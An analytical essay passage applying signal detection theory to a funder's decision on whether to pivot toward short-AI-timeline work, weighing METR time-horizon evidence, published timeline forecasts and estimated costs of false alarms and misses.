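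*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how evaluators can also miss a crossing because they run out of money for difficult tests. In the model, doubling a task's length doubles the cost of testing an AI system on it, and evaluators on a limited budget drop the longest tasks first. Every three months from 2025 to 2030, they check whether a steadily improving system has reached a time horizon of about 12 days.

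Bova compared two ways of making this check. Evaluators who fitted METR's logistic curve detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts. Others added up success rates, weighting harder tasks more, and waited for the total to reach a set score. They detected the crossing late unless they had nearly the full budget, and larger cuts made them more likely to miss it entirely.

Suppose a test has five levels worth 1 to 5 points, and the alarm threshold is 9 points out of 15. If evaluators drop the two hardest levels, the highest possible score is 6, so even a perfect system cannot set off the alarm. The logistic method can still work because it uses results on easier tasks to estimate performance on harder ones.

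The simulation favours the logistic method because the simulated systems succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the method fits, which may not be true of real systems. If a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found lay just beyond the longest affordable task, evaluators would underestimate the horizon and raise the alarm late. A steep stretch there would make them raise it early. Even a perfectly timed alarm would show only that a system had reached a 12-day horizon, which could also happen in a long-timeline world.

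### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argued in 2017 that no event will make everyone agree that advanced AI is close. He began with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

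Yudkowsky concluded that people often fail to act because they fear looking foolish, even when the evidence is good. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. But people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will be embarrassed to leave. He expected no advance in AI to have this effect.

Embarrassment adds to the false-alarm cost. If the funder would lose 2 extra units of reputation when it pivoted alone and was wrong, its false-alarm cost would rise from 1 to 3 and its action probability from 16.7% to 37.5%. A public alarm that removed the embarrassment would lower the action probability again, so the funder might pivot without having learned anything new about timelines.

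Some readers of the argument replied that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and that a group of organisations could likewise choose an AI advance beforehand, somewhat arbitrarily, and agree to act when it happened. Another suggestion was to ask researchers what would count as an alarm for them and how much warning it would give. One reader had regarded a computer winning at the board game Go as such a sign and became far more worried when it happened, though many people they had talked to became even more worried.

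Another reader compared waiting for advanced AI to waiting for a 1 on a 20-sided die. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If the last step towards automated research is a sudden insight of this kind, measurements made beforehand have a d′ of zero and the funder can rely only on its base rate. The steady rise in time horizons is evidence against the strictest version of this view, but it does not rule out a sudden final step in another ability.

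Measurements have influenced the public more than Yudkowsky's argument might suggest. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's time-horizon chart helped build support for slowing AI development before the idea became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. But the measurements have not produced agreement. Naam published his case against the charts about two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic. Yudkowsky's claim is also about what the public will accept, and a funder can decide that its own threshold has been reached without public agreement.

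### Why nobody can measure d′ directly

A laboratory measures d′ by counting hits and false alarms in many cases with known answers. Fully automated AI research has not arrived, so it was more than three years away at every date before December 2023, and the funder can treat those dates as known long-timeline cases. It could estimate its false-alarm rate by checking how often its indicators would have led it to pivot on those dates. But it can't calculate a hit rate, because no past date has turned out to be in a short-timeline world.

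Even the false-alarm rate from those years would be a poor guide. The dates all belong to one history, so they are not independent trials, and conditions then were very different from now. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. If timelines are long today, research automation is still more than three years away even though public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. The funder could instead test its indicators on smaller milestones, such as a model passing a particular benchmark. This would provide many cases with known outcomes, but indicators that predict benchmark scores might not predict automated research.

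Adding more indicators helps less than it might seem, because their errors tend to be correlated. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures of AI sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If training on checkable tasks raises scores without bringing automated research much closer, METR's horizon and the ECI could both be misleadingly high even if timelines are long.

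For n indicators that each have the same d′, and a correlation of r between every pair within each world, the combined value is:

combined d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

The table uses a d′ of 1 for each indicator.

| Number of indicators | Combined d′ if independent | Combined d′ if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.35 |

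With a correlation of 0.5, no number of indicators can raise the combined d′ above 1.41. A weaker indicator with different errors can add more than another good one of the same kind. If the funder already has four of the correlated indicators, a fifth raises the combined d′ from 1.26 to 1.29, while an independent indicator with a d′ of only 0.5 raises it to 1.36. Tests of judgement and records of real research work are therefore worth collecting even if they are noisier than benchmarks.

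The funder still has to guess d′, but it can calculate how much a wrong guess would matter. The next table gives the funder's losses over 100 decisions, with a base rate of 20% and a cost ratio of 5. It assumes the funder knows the distribution of scores in a long-timeline world.

| True d′ | Acts as if d′ is 0.25 | Acts as if d′ is 1 | Acts as if d′ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.7 | 82.3 | 88.8 |
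| 1 | 66.1 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| 2 | 62.6 | 35.5 | 28.3 |

Always pivoting, regardless of the evidence, would lose 80 units. A funder that mistakes very weak evidence for good evidence therefore does worse than one that ignores it, and a funder that treats good evidence as nearly worthless gives up most of its benefit. Assuming d′ is 1 loses at most about 7 units more than knowing the true value, so with these losses a moderate guess is safer than fully trusting or dismissing the measurements.

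## Whether forecasts can supply the base rate

The funder's base rate for fully automated AI research arriving within three years has to be a judged probability, a number for how strongly someone expects an event after weighing the reasons for and against it. Fully automated AI research has never arrived, so there are no past cases to count. By contrast, a doctor choosing a cut-off for a tuberculosis test can look up how common the disease is in the region, and a tornado forecaster can count past storms.

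The judgement matters a great deal. In the table below, d′ is 1 and the cost ratio is 5 throughout. The last column gives the funder's loss over 100 decisions under each criterion if the right base rate is 20%.

| Base rate | Criterion | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Loss if 20% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 14% | 46% | 64.6 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 39% | 77% | 54.8 |
| 50% | −1.11 | 87% | 98% | 71.1 |

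With a base rate of 10%, the funder pivots only if its score is above the average for a short-timeline world, while with 50% it pivots unless the score is unusually low even for a long-timeline world. A well-informed person could defend any of these base rates by citing a forecast published in 2026.

### Four forecasts in a year

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published four sets of forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026. They cover several milestones that are easy to confuse. An automated coder could replace all of an AI company's coders. A superhuman AI researcher would also match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, so the company would no longer need human researchers. A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, would be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The funder's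 short-timeline world, in which AI research is fully automated within three years, corresponds most closely to the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher.

The first three forecasts focused on the automated coder. The table gives the dates by which two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought it had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
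| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) produced the December dates by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that an automated coder might need, then adjusting for changes in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development. The model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. Most of that change came from correcting how the model represented AI's contribution to research, so the shift reflected little new evidence about the world.

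In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier mainly because of new METR data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80%-success horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The August forecast, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe, added two methods that do not depend on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

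months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, in a study that it thought was biased downwards. The wait is 33 months if the current uplift is 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other estimates are kept.

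The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group had not been clear about this before, and that some of its forecasters had already been assuming it although the group's published notes implied otherwise. The funder's two worlds are defined by what actually happens, so the funder has to allow for a government or the companies slowing development. If it puts the chance of automated research within three years at 80% without a deliberate slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past three years, its probability should be 60%.

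In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His August median of November 2027 was for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone, so comparing that date with the new forecast would understate the change.

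The group took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

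A result this unlikely under the model may mean that progress is unusually fast or that the model is wrong. Suppose the funder had been 80% confident in the model, and thought the chance of such a speed-up was 4% if the model was right and 30% if it was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, the funder should be 65% confident that the model is wrong. It would then have little reason to trust the February date, which comes from the same model. The simpler extrapolations are less exposed to this problem, though they share some of the same data. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

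Other readers of METR's report changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

### Wider and later forecasts

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should have wide distributions rather than short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many of their peers are wrong. Many of those peers have wide ranges too. When Ord was writing, before METR's report, Kokotajlo's most likely year for a TED-AI was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Likewise, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, 2027 was the most likely year, not the median. A funder needs the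 probability of arrival before its own deadline, which neither a median nor a most likely year provides.

Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He therefore gives a 10% chance to the funder's three-year period. His milestone is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. The funder's milestone, automated AI research, would probably come earlier, so his probability for it should be higher than 10%.

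His argument supports a wide distribution but does not establish how much of it should fall in the next three years. A distribution that spans a century could put 5% or 30% in those years, and with an action probability of 16.7%, those figures lead to opposite decisions.

Larger groups of experts expect AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.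 Superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

Different definitions cannot explain all of the gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project. A TED-AI has to match the best experts, a higher standard of performance than the panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's cost limit and its requirement that most members agree would delay its date somewhat, but probably not by decades. The panel also answered before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

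The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while the median date for machines that could do the same for every occupation was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date partly to the time companies would need to adopt the machines. But according to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, the question about occupations asked only when such machines could be built. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents lacked a settled view.

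The survey also asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can shift the median by 10 to 15 years. Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to framing. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), an earlier survey asked about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of 1 in some number and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. A funder that consults experts should therefore ask for the probability by its own deadline, and ask in more than one way.

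On Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, the median predicted date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues caution that such platforms need checkable criteria, which tends to make the milestone easier to reach and the predicted date earlier.

Some researchers doubt that plans should be based on a date for advanced AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how soon its effects arrive. Electricity, for example, took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. The three researchers take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

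A funder could accept all of this and still give a high probability to a short-timeline world, because that world requires only that AI research be automated. Slow adoption would mainly change the costs, since slow research could still be useful after that milestone. But the three researchers also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If automating research depends on open-ended work, this gap is a reason to use a lower base rate.

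### What the forecasters' records show

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they consider 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Nobody can check this for forecasts of automated AI research, because none has come true and most of the deadlines are still ahead. Forecasts of smaller steps can be checked, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025.

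| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

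The forecasters did well on some benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. About half of them expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of the forecasters who expected it later, so the results give the funder almost no reason to prefer either group's timelines. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about how close an AI with those scores would be to automating research.

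The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts in 2022, provides a longer test. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had been settled. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may be underestimating it too. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

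The AI Futures Project has made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Then, in November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

A funder might therefore move the panel's dates earlier and the AI Futures Project's dates later. But it has no good way to decide how far, because forecasters can overestimate or underestimate benchmark scores for reasons unrelated to when research will be automated. Forecasters may also have already corrected for their past errors. In December, for example, Lifland chose a later date than his model gave, to allow for mistakes in the model.

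### Working out how strong the evidence was

A funder that doesn't trust a forecaster's probability can still learn something from how much it changed. Dividing the new odds by the old odds gives the likelihood ratio that the revision implies. For example, a move from 20% to 50% implies a ratio of 4, which would raise a funder's own probability from 10% to 31% if the funder agreed about the evidence.

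The November revision allows a rough calculation of this kind. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives Kokotajlo's August probability of a TED-AI by the end of 2027 as 23%. If his November figure was somewhere in the group's range of 35% to 65%, the implied likelihood ratio is between 1.8 and 6.2, which would raise a base rate of 10% to between 17% and 41%. The lowest ratio would be just enough to bring a funder with Ord's 10% to its action probability.

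This result is only a guide to how the funder should treat METR's assessment. The assessment was the largest reason for the revision but not the only one, so the ratio for the assessment alone was probably lower. The ratio also applies specifically to whether a TED-AI will arrive by the end of 2027, and the same evidence may be stronger or weaker on whether AI research will be automated within three years.

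The calculation also fails if the forecaster changed something other than their evidence. The December model moved its date for coding automation years later mainly because the group had corrected its modelling, and a funder should not treat that correction as evidence for long timelines. The August dates came after the group clarified what it was forecasting. The August and November dates are safer to compare, because both assume no deliberate slowdown.

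A forecaster may also publish a probability before accounting for all their evidence. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected to revise his forecast in that direction within a few months. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, so anyone who expects to revise in one direction should do so now. His April revision therefore partly reflects evidence he already had in December, and attributing the whole change to the new METR data would give that data too much weight.

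Mowshowitz similarly complains that people reacting to METR's report should have made many of these revisions months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that AI was speeding up their work. For a funder that had believed them, the report would have a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### Why a forecast and a trend should not both count

A funder who takes the latest forecast as a base rate and then updates it on METR's time-horizon trend counts the trend twice. The AI Futures Project's model uses METR's data directly, and almost anyone forecasting AI in 2026 will have seen METR's chart.

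Counting the trend twice can change the decision. Suppose a forecaster who has already taken the trend into account gives a short-timeline world a probability of 12%. That is below the funder's action probability of 16.7%, so the funder should stay. If the funder treats the 12% as a base rate and multiplies the odds by 1.6, the trend's likelihood ratio in an earlier example, it gets 18% and pivots.

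The remedy is to skip the criterion and compare a current forecast directly with the action probability, because the forecast already estimates p, the probability after all the evidence. A funder needs the base rate and the likelihood ratio only if it is working out p for itself, and the base rate should then come from a forecast made before the evidence arrived. The August forecast could serve as the base rate for weighing METR's later assessment of Anthropic, but not for weighing the time-horizon trend, which it already included.

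Evidence that arrives after a forecast should change a probability based on that forecast only to the extent that it would have surprised the forecaster. For example, METR published a doubling time of 3.6 months ten days after the AI Futures Project's November revision. Kokotajlo had been assuming a doubling time of 4 months since April, so this result should hardly change a probability based on his forecast.

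Agreement between forecasts can lead to the same mistake. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because his three methods gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices. Sarma and colleagues likewise see the move towards earlier dates in surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models as a stronger signal because they consider the methods independent. The methods are only partly independent, since the people using them react to the same new AI models and read each other's work.

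A funder that cannot decide which forecasters to believe can average their probabilities, giving more weight to those it trusts more. Suppose it takes the November forecast to imply a 60% probability for its own milestone, after allowing for a possible slowdown, and takes everyone else's view to imply 10%. At the funder's cost ratio of 5, the average exceeds the action probability if the November forecast gets more than 13% of the weight. The forecast would need more than 47% of the weight at a cost ratio of 2, and more than 80% if the costs were equal.

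## Whether the costs of pivoting too early or too late can be estimated

The funder's cost ratio determines how much weight it must give the November forecast before it pivots, and the ratio of 5 was invented. To estimate the ratio, the funder would have to judge what each plan would achieve in each kind of world, and no one has yet observed a short-timeline world.

### What goes into each cost

To estimate the cost of a false alarm, the funder starts with what the slow research it stopped funding would have achieved in a long-timeline world. It subtracts what the quick work achieves in that world, then adds the cost of returning to slow research, since some staff will have found other jobs and universities that lost one grant may be wary of the next.

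The cost of a miss is what the quick projects would have achieved before the milestone, minus what the funder's slow research contributes anyway and what the funder could still do at the last minute.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. The funder can buy research or influence over AI development, or save its money and let it grow. In some versions of the model, it receives a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is close. Being able to spend 10% of its money in the six months after the alarm makes success 36% more likely than having no alarm. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, the gain is 56%. The inputs are guesses, but the results suggest that a funder with savings and some warning would lose less from a miss than one that had committed everything to slow research.

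The funder must also avoid counting the chance of a short timeline twice. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so he values a book project at 80% of what it would otherwise be worth. This is a sound way to value a book, but the discount must not go into the payoff matrix, because the funder will later multiply those payoffs by the probability of each timeline. If the discount cut the value of slow research in a long-timeline world from 10 to 8, quick work, valued at 9, would look better even in that world. The funder would then pivot whatever the evidence.

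### How much good an organisation can do on each timeline

The most detailed published comparison is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It considers three worlds, in which full automation of AI research arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought sets aside how probable each one is and asks how much good an organisation could do in it, which it calls leverage. For work to prevent AI from taking over the world:

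impact = reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

The second factor is included because preventing a takeover achieves less if people then ruin the future in some other way. Mia and Will each estimated this factor by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes no takeover and good outcomes in the rows above it. The table gives Mia's figure first and Will's second.

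| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They avoid errors in reflection and in bargaining with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.043 |

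*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a copy of the note posted on a discussion forum, defines 0 on the scale as the value of the future after an AI takeover and 1 as the value of the best achievable future.

By Mia's estimates, the future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and by Will's, 54% more. Forethought rounds this to a range of 30% to 50%. The 2027 future scores lower than the 2035 one mainly because a sudden leap in AI could let a few people seize power. The 2045 future also scores lower, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence. Forethought gives Mia's 2045 value as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.157, so by her estimates the 2035 future is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93% more.

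Mia's estimates of the future's value are about four or five times Will's, mostly because she is far more hopeful about the values of people in power. They agree more closely on how the timelines compare, because a disagreement that affects every timeline equally cancels out. The ranking is still fragile. Forethought had expected the longer timelines to rank higher, and warns that estimates made on another day could easily have put 2027 first.

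### Why funders and researchers get different answers

By Mia's estimates, someone working to prevent a takeover has more leverage on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk at least 29% more there than on the 2035 one; by Will's, the threshold is 54%. A researcher who could reduce the risk 50% more on the 2027 timeline should therefore aim at 2027 by Mia's estimates but, narrowly, at 2035 by Will's.

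Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. If research is automated by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because new projects take time to start and new researchers take time to train. For the same reason, a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by then. On a longer timeline, the funder could expand its grants gradually and might be able to pay for many AI researchers that people can still control. Forethought therefore advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035.

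An organisation trying to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups, should look further ahead. Its work matters only if there is no AI takeover, and Forethought considers a takeover less likely on long timelines.

These estimates don't supply the values in the funder's payoff matrix. Leverage compares what an organisation can achieve in two different worlds, whereas the cost of an error compares two plans in the same world. A funder might be able to do a great deal of good on a short timeline and already be doing most of it through existing programmes. Its leverage would be high and its miss cost close to zero.

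However, Forethought's figures could adjust a matrix the funder had already filled in. Suppose the funder had measured its costs as changes in the probability of a takeover, and found that the cost of a miss was 5 times that of a false alarm. If a long timeline means 2035, avoiding a takeover is worth more in the long-timeline row, so the false-alarm cost rises by 29% or 54%, depending on whose estimates the funder uses. The ratio then falls to 3.9 or 3.2, both below 4, the point at which a funder with a base rate of 20% should stop pivoting by default. If a long timeline means 2045, the ratio rises to 6.7 by Mia's estimates and 5.1 by Will's.

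### The loss from following the wrong plan

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the earlier spending model to compare two plans in the same world. He found the best spending schedule for a forecast with a median of 2027 and for another with a median of 2039, then calculated how much a funder would gain by switching to the right schedule after following the wrong one.

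According to his summary, a funder that was almost certain of the later forecast would improve its chance of success by 40% if it learned that the earlier one was right and changed its schedule. The opposite correction would improve it by 20%. These percentages are relative to different starting chances, so they don't show that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. For example, if the wrong schedule gives a 10% chance of success when the earlier forecast is right and a 20% chance when the later one is right, both errors lose 4 percentage points and the cost ratio is 1.

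Cook's discussion of his results also suggests the opposite of his summary, because he finds the largest gains for funders that are wrongly confident in short timelines. That would make the false alarm the worse error. His model therefore doesn't clearly show which error is worse. The model also addresses only when to spend money, and a funder that spends at the right time can still fund work that is too slow.

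### Whether it is easier to change from quick work to slow work

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that people should plan for an early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. The usual reply is that resources spent on a speculative scenario are not available for present problems. In a more specific version of the argument, a commenter on Ord's essay expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines are long, more so than work aimed at long timelines would be if they are short.

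The first half of that claim concerns a single entry in the funder's payoff matrix, the 9 for quick work in a long-timeline world. Changing it to 8 doubles the false-alarm cost and reduces the cost ratio from 5 to 2.5. Changing it to 9.5 raises the ratio to 10. When quick and slow work are worth nearly the same on long timelines, a small disagreement about how well quick work transfers makes a large difference to the ratio.

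Some arguments support a high figure. Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can later turn to other problems, and Cook notes that people doing urgent work gain skills from it. But Forethought warns that organisations lose something if they postpone all long-term work. Ord gives examples of work that takes many years, such as founding a research field or training students. Giving What We Can, the charitable pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members.

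Postponing a programme's growth can leave it much smaller later. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, from which much AI safety work comes, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If a programme growing at that rate stands still for three years while the funder does quick work, and then resumes its earlier growth, it will be 25% to 49% smaller at any later date than it would have been without the pause. The funder could make up the difference only if extra money later made the programme grow faster than before. Money may do that for a grant scheme that already has more good applicants than it can support, but it can't replace the years a new student needs to gain experience.

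### Why the costs remain uncertain

A hospital can estimate the costs of both errors by following patients whose cancer it missed and patients it tested unnecessarily. The funder will see only the outcome of the plan it chooses, and even years later it will have to guess what the other plan would have achieved. Other organisations' past decisions don't supply the missing estimate, because a cost ratio inferred from a decision reflects what the decision-maker valued or assumed, which may have been wrong. Kaivanto's doubt that anyone can list the costs of general-purpose AI applies particularly to the cost of a miss.

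The costs also depend on what other funders do. In Cook and Corlouer's model, starting with ten times as much money only roughly doubles the chance of success. If the best quick projects already have money, the funder's pivot adds less. A peer's pivot is evidence of a short timeline, which makes pivoting more attractive, but it may also use up good opportunities. For the informed peer in the earlier example, the two effects cancel if the peer's pivot reduces the funder's miss cost from 5 to about 2.6.

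News about AI can likewise change both the probability and the costs. Suppose a new result raises the funder's probability of a short-timeline world from 20% to 30%, but also suggests the milestone would come within months. Many of the quick projects would then finish too late, and the miss cost might fall from 5 to 2. Before the news, the funder should have pivoted, because the ratio of the miss cost to the false-alarm cost was 5 and had to be above 4. After the news, it should stay, because the ratio is 2 and has to be above 2.3.

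More research would not settle every disagreement, because some are about values. Two funders could agree on every forecast and still differ on whether preventing a takeover matters more than improving the future without one. Even regulators of familiar dangers disagree widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a review of the risks that different industries and countries accept, in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

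### Using estimates that nobody fully trusts

Koessler and colleagues consider a similar problem for AI developers, who could set a risk threshold (the greatest probability and severity of harm they will accept) and compare each new model's estimated risk with it. They think this approach is right in principle but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to support it. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst harms may be rare, and companies have an incentive to produce low estimates.

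They recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, meaning abilities that a model must not reach without extra safeguards. Tests can measure abilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risk, so developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates should inform both the choice of thresholds and the decisions, but not determine either. For example, if a model exceeds a risk threshold, the developer might report it to the board or run more tests.

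A funder could similarly use a rough cost ratio to choose an action probability, and then name events that would probably raise its estimate above that probability, such as an outside assessor finding that AI had tripled a company's research speed. If such an event happened, the board would meet to decide whether to pivot. Choosing the events in advance would make it harder for the board to decide later that the evidence was too weak, which is one of Koessler and colleagues' main reasons for having thresholds.

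Their advice on caution applies less well to funders. They favour a margin of safety that grows with how serious and irreversible the harm is. A developer can usually create this margin by adding safeguards or delaying a release. A funder that lowers its threshold to be safe makes a miss less likely but a false alarm more likely, and closing a ten-year programme because of a false alarm may also be irreversible.

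### How precise the ratio has to be

Suppose the true cost ratio is 5, but the funder sets its criterion using a different ratio. As before, the base rate is 20% and d′ is 1. If the funder always pivoted, whatever its evidence, its expected loss would be 0.80 units. Using the evidence with the right ratio reduces this to 0.55. The last column shows how much of that reduction the funder keeps when it uses each wrong ratio.

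| Assumed ratio | Criterion | Expected loss | Benefit of the evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.84 | None |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.67 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 100% |
| 10 | −0.42 | 0.61 | 76% |
| 20 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 35% |

Doubling the ratio adds only 0.06 units to the expected loss, because the loss changes little near the best criterion. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, showed that such "flat maxima" occur in many kinds of decision, and said researchers had already rediscovered them perhaps a dozen times. Maddox and Bohil cite the pair's 1982 article on the subject in *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*.

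In one of Winterfeldt and Edwards's examples, a person earns the same for either kind of correct answer, so they should act when the probability is above 50%. If all probabilities are equally common, moving that threshold to 25% or 75% loses only about 8% of their earnings. Winterfeldt and Edwards also found that misplacing the criterion by one standard deviation usually loses about 10%.

Expressing a mistake as a percentage of total earnings can make it look smaller than it is. Under the payoff matrix, the funder's best policy has an expected value of 8.65, and assuming a ratio of 2 lowers it by only 1.4%, because most of that value does not depend on the criterion. The same mistake loses nearly half of the benefit of having evidence. Winterfeldt and Edwards similarly point out that 1% of a billion-dollar decision is still $10 million.

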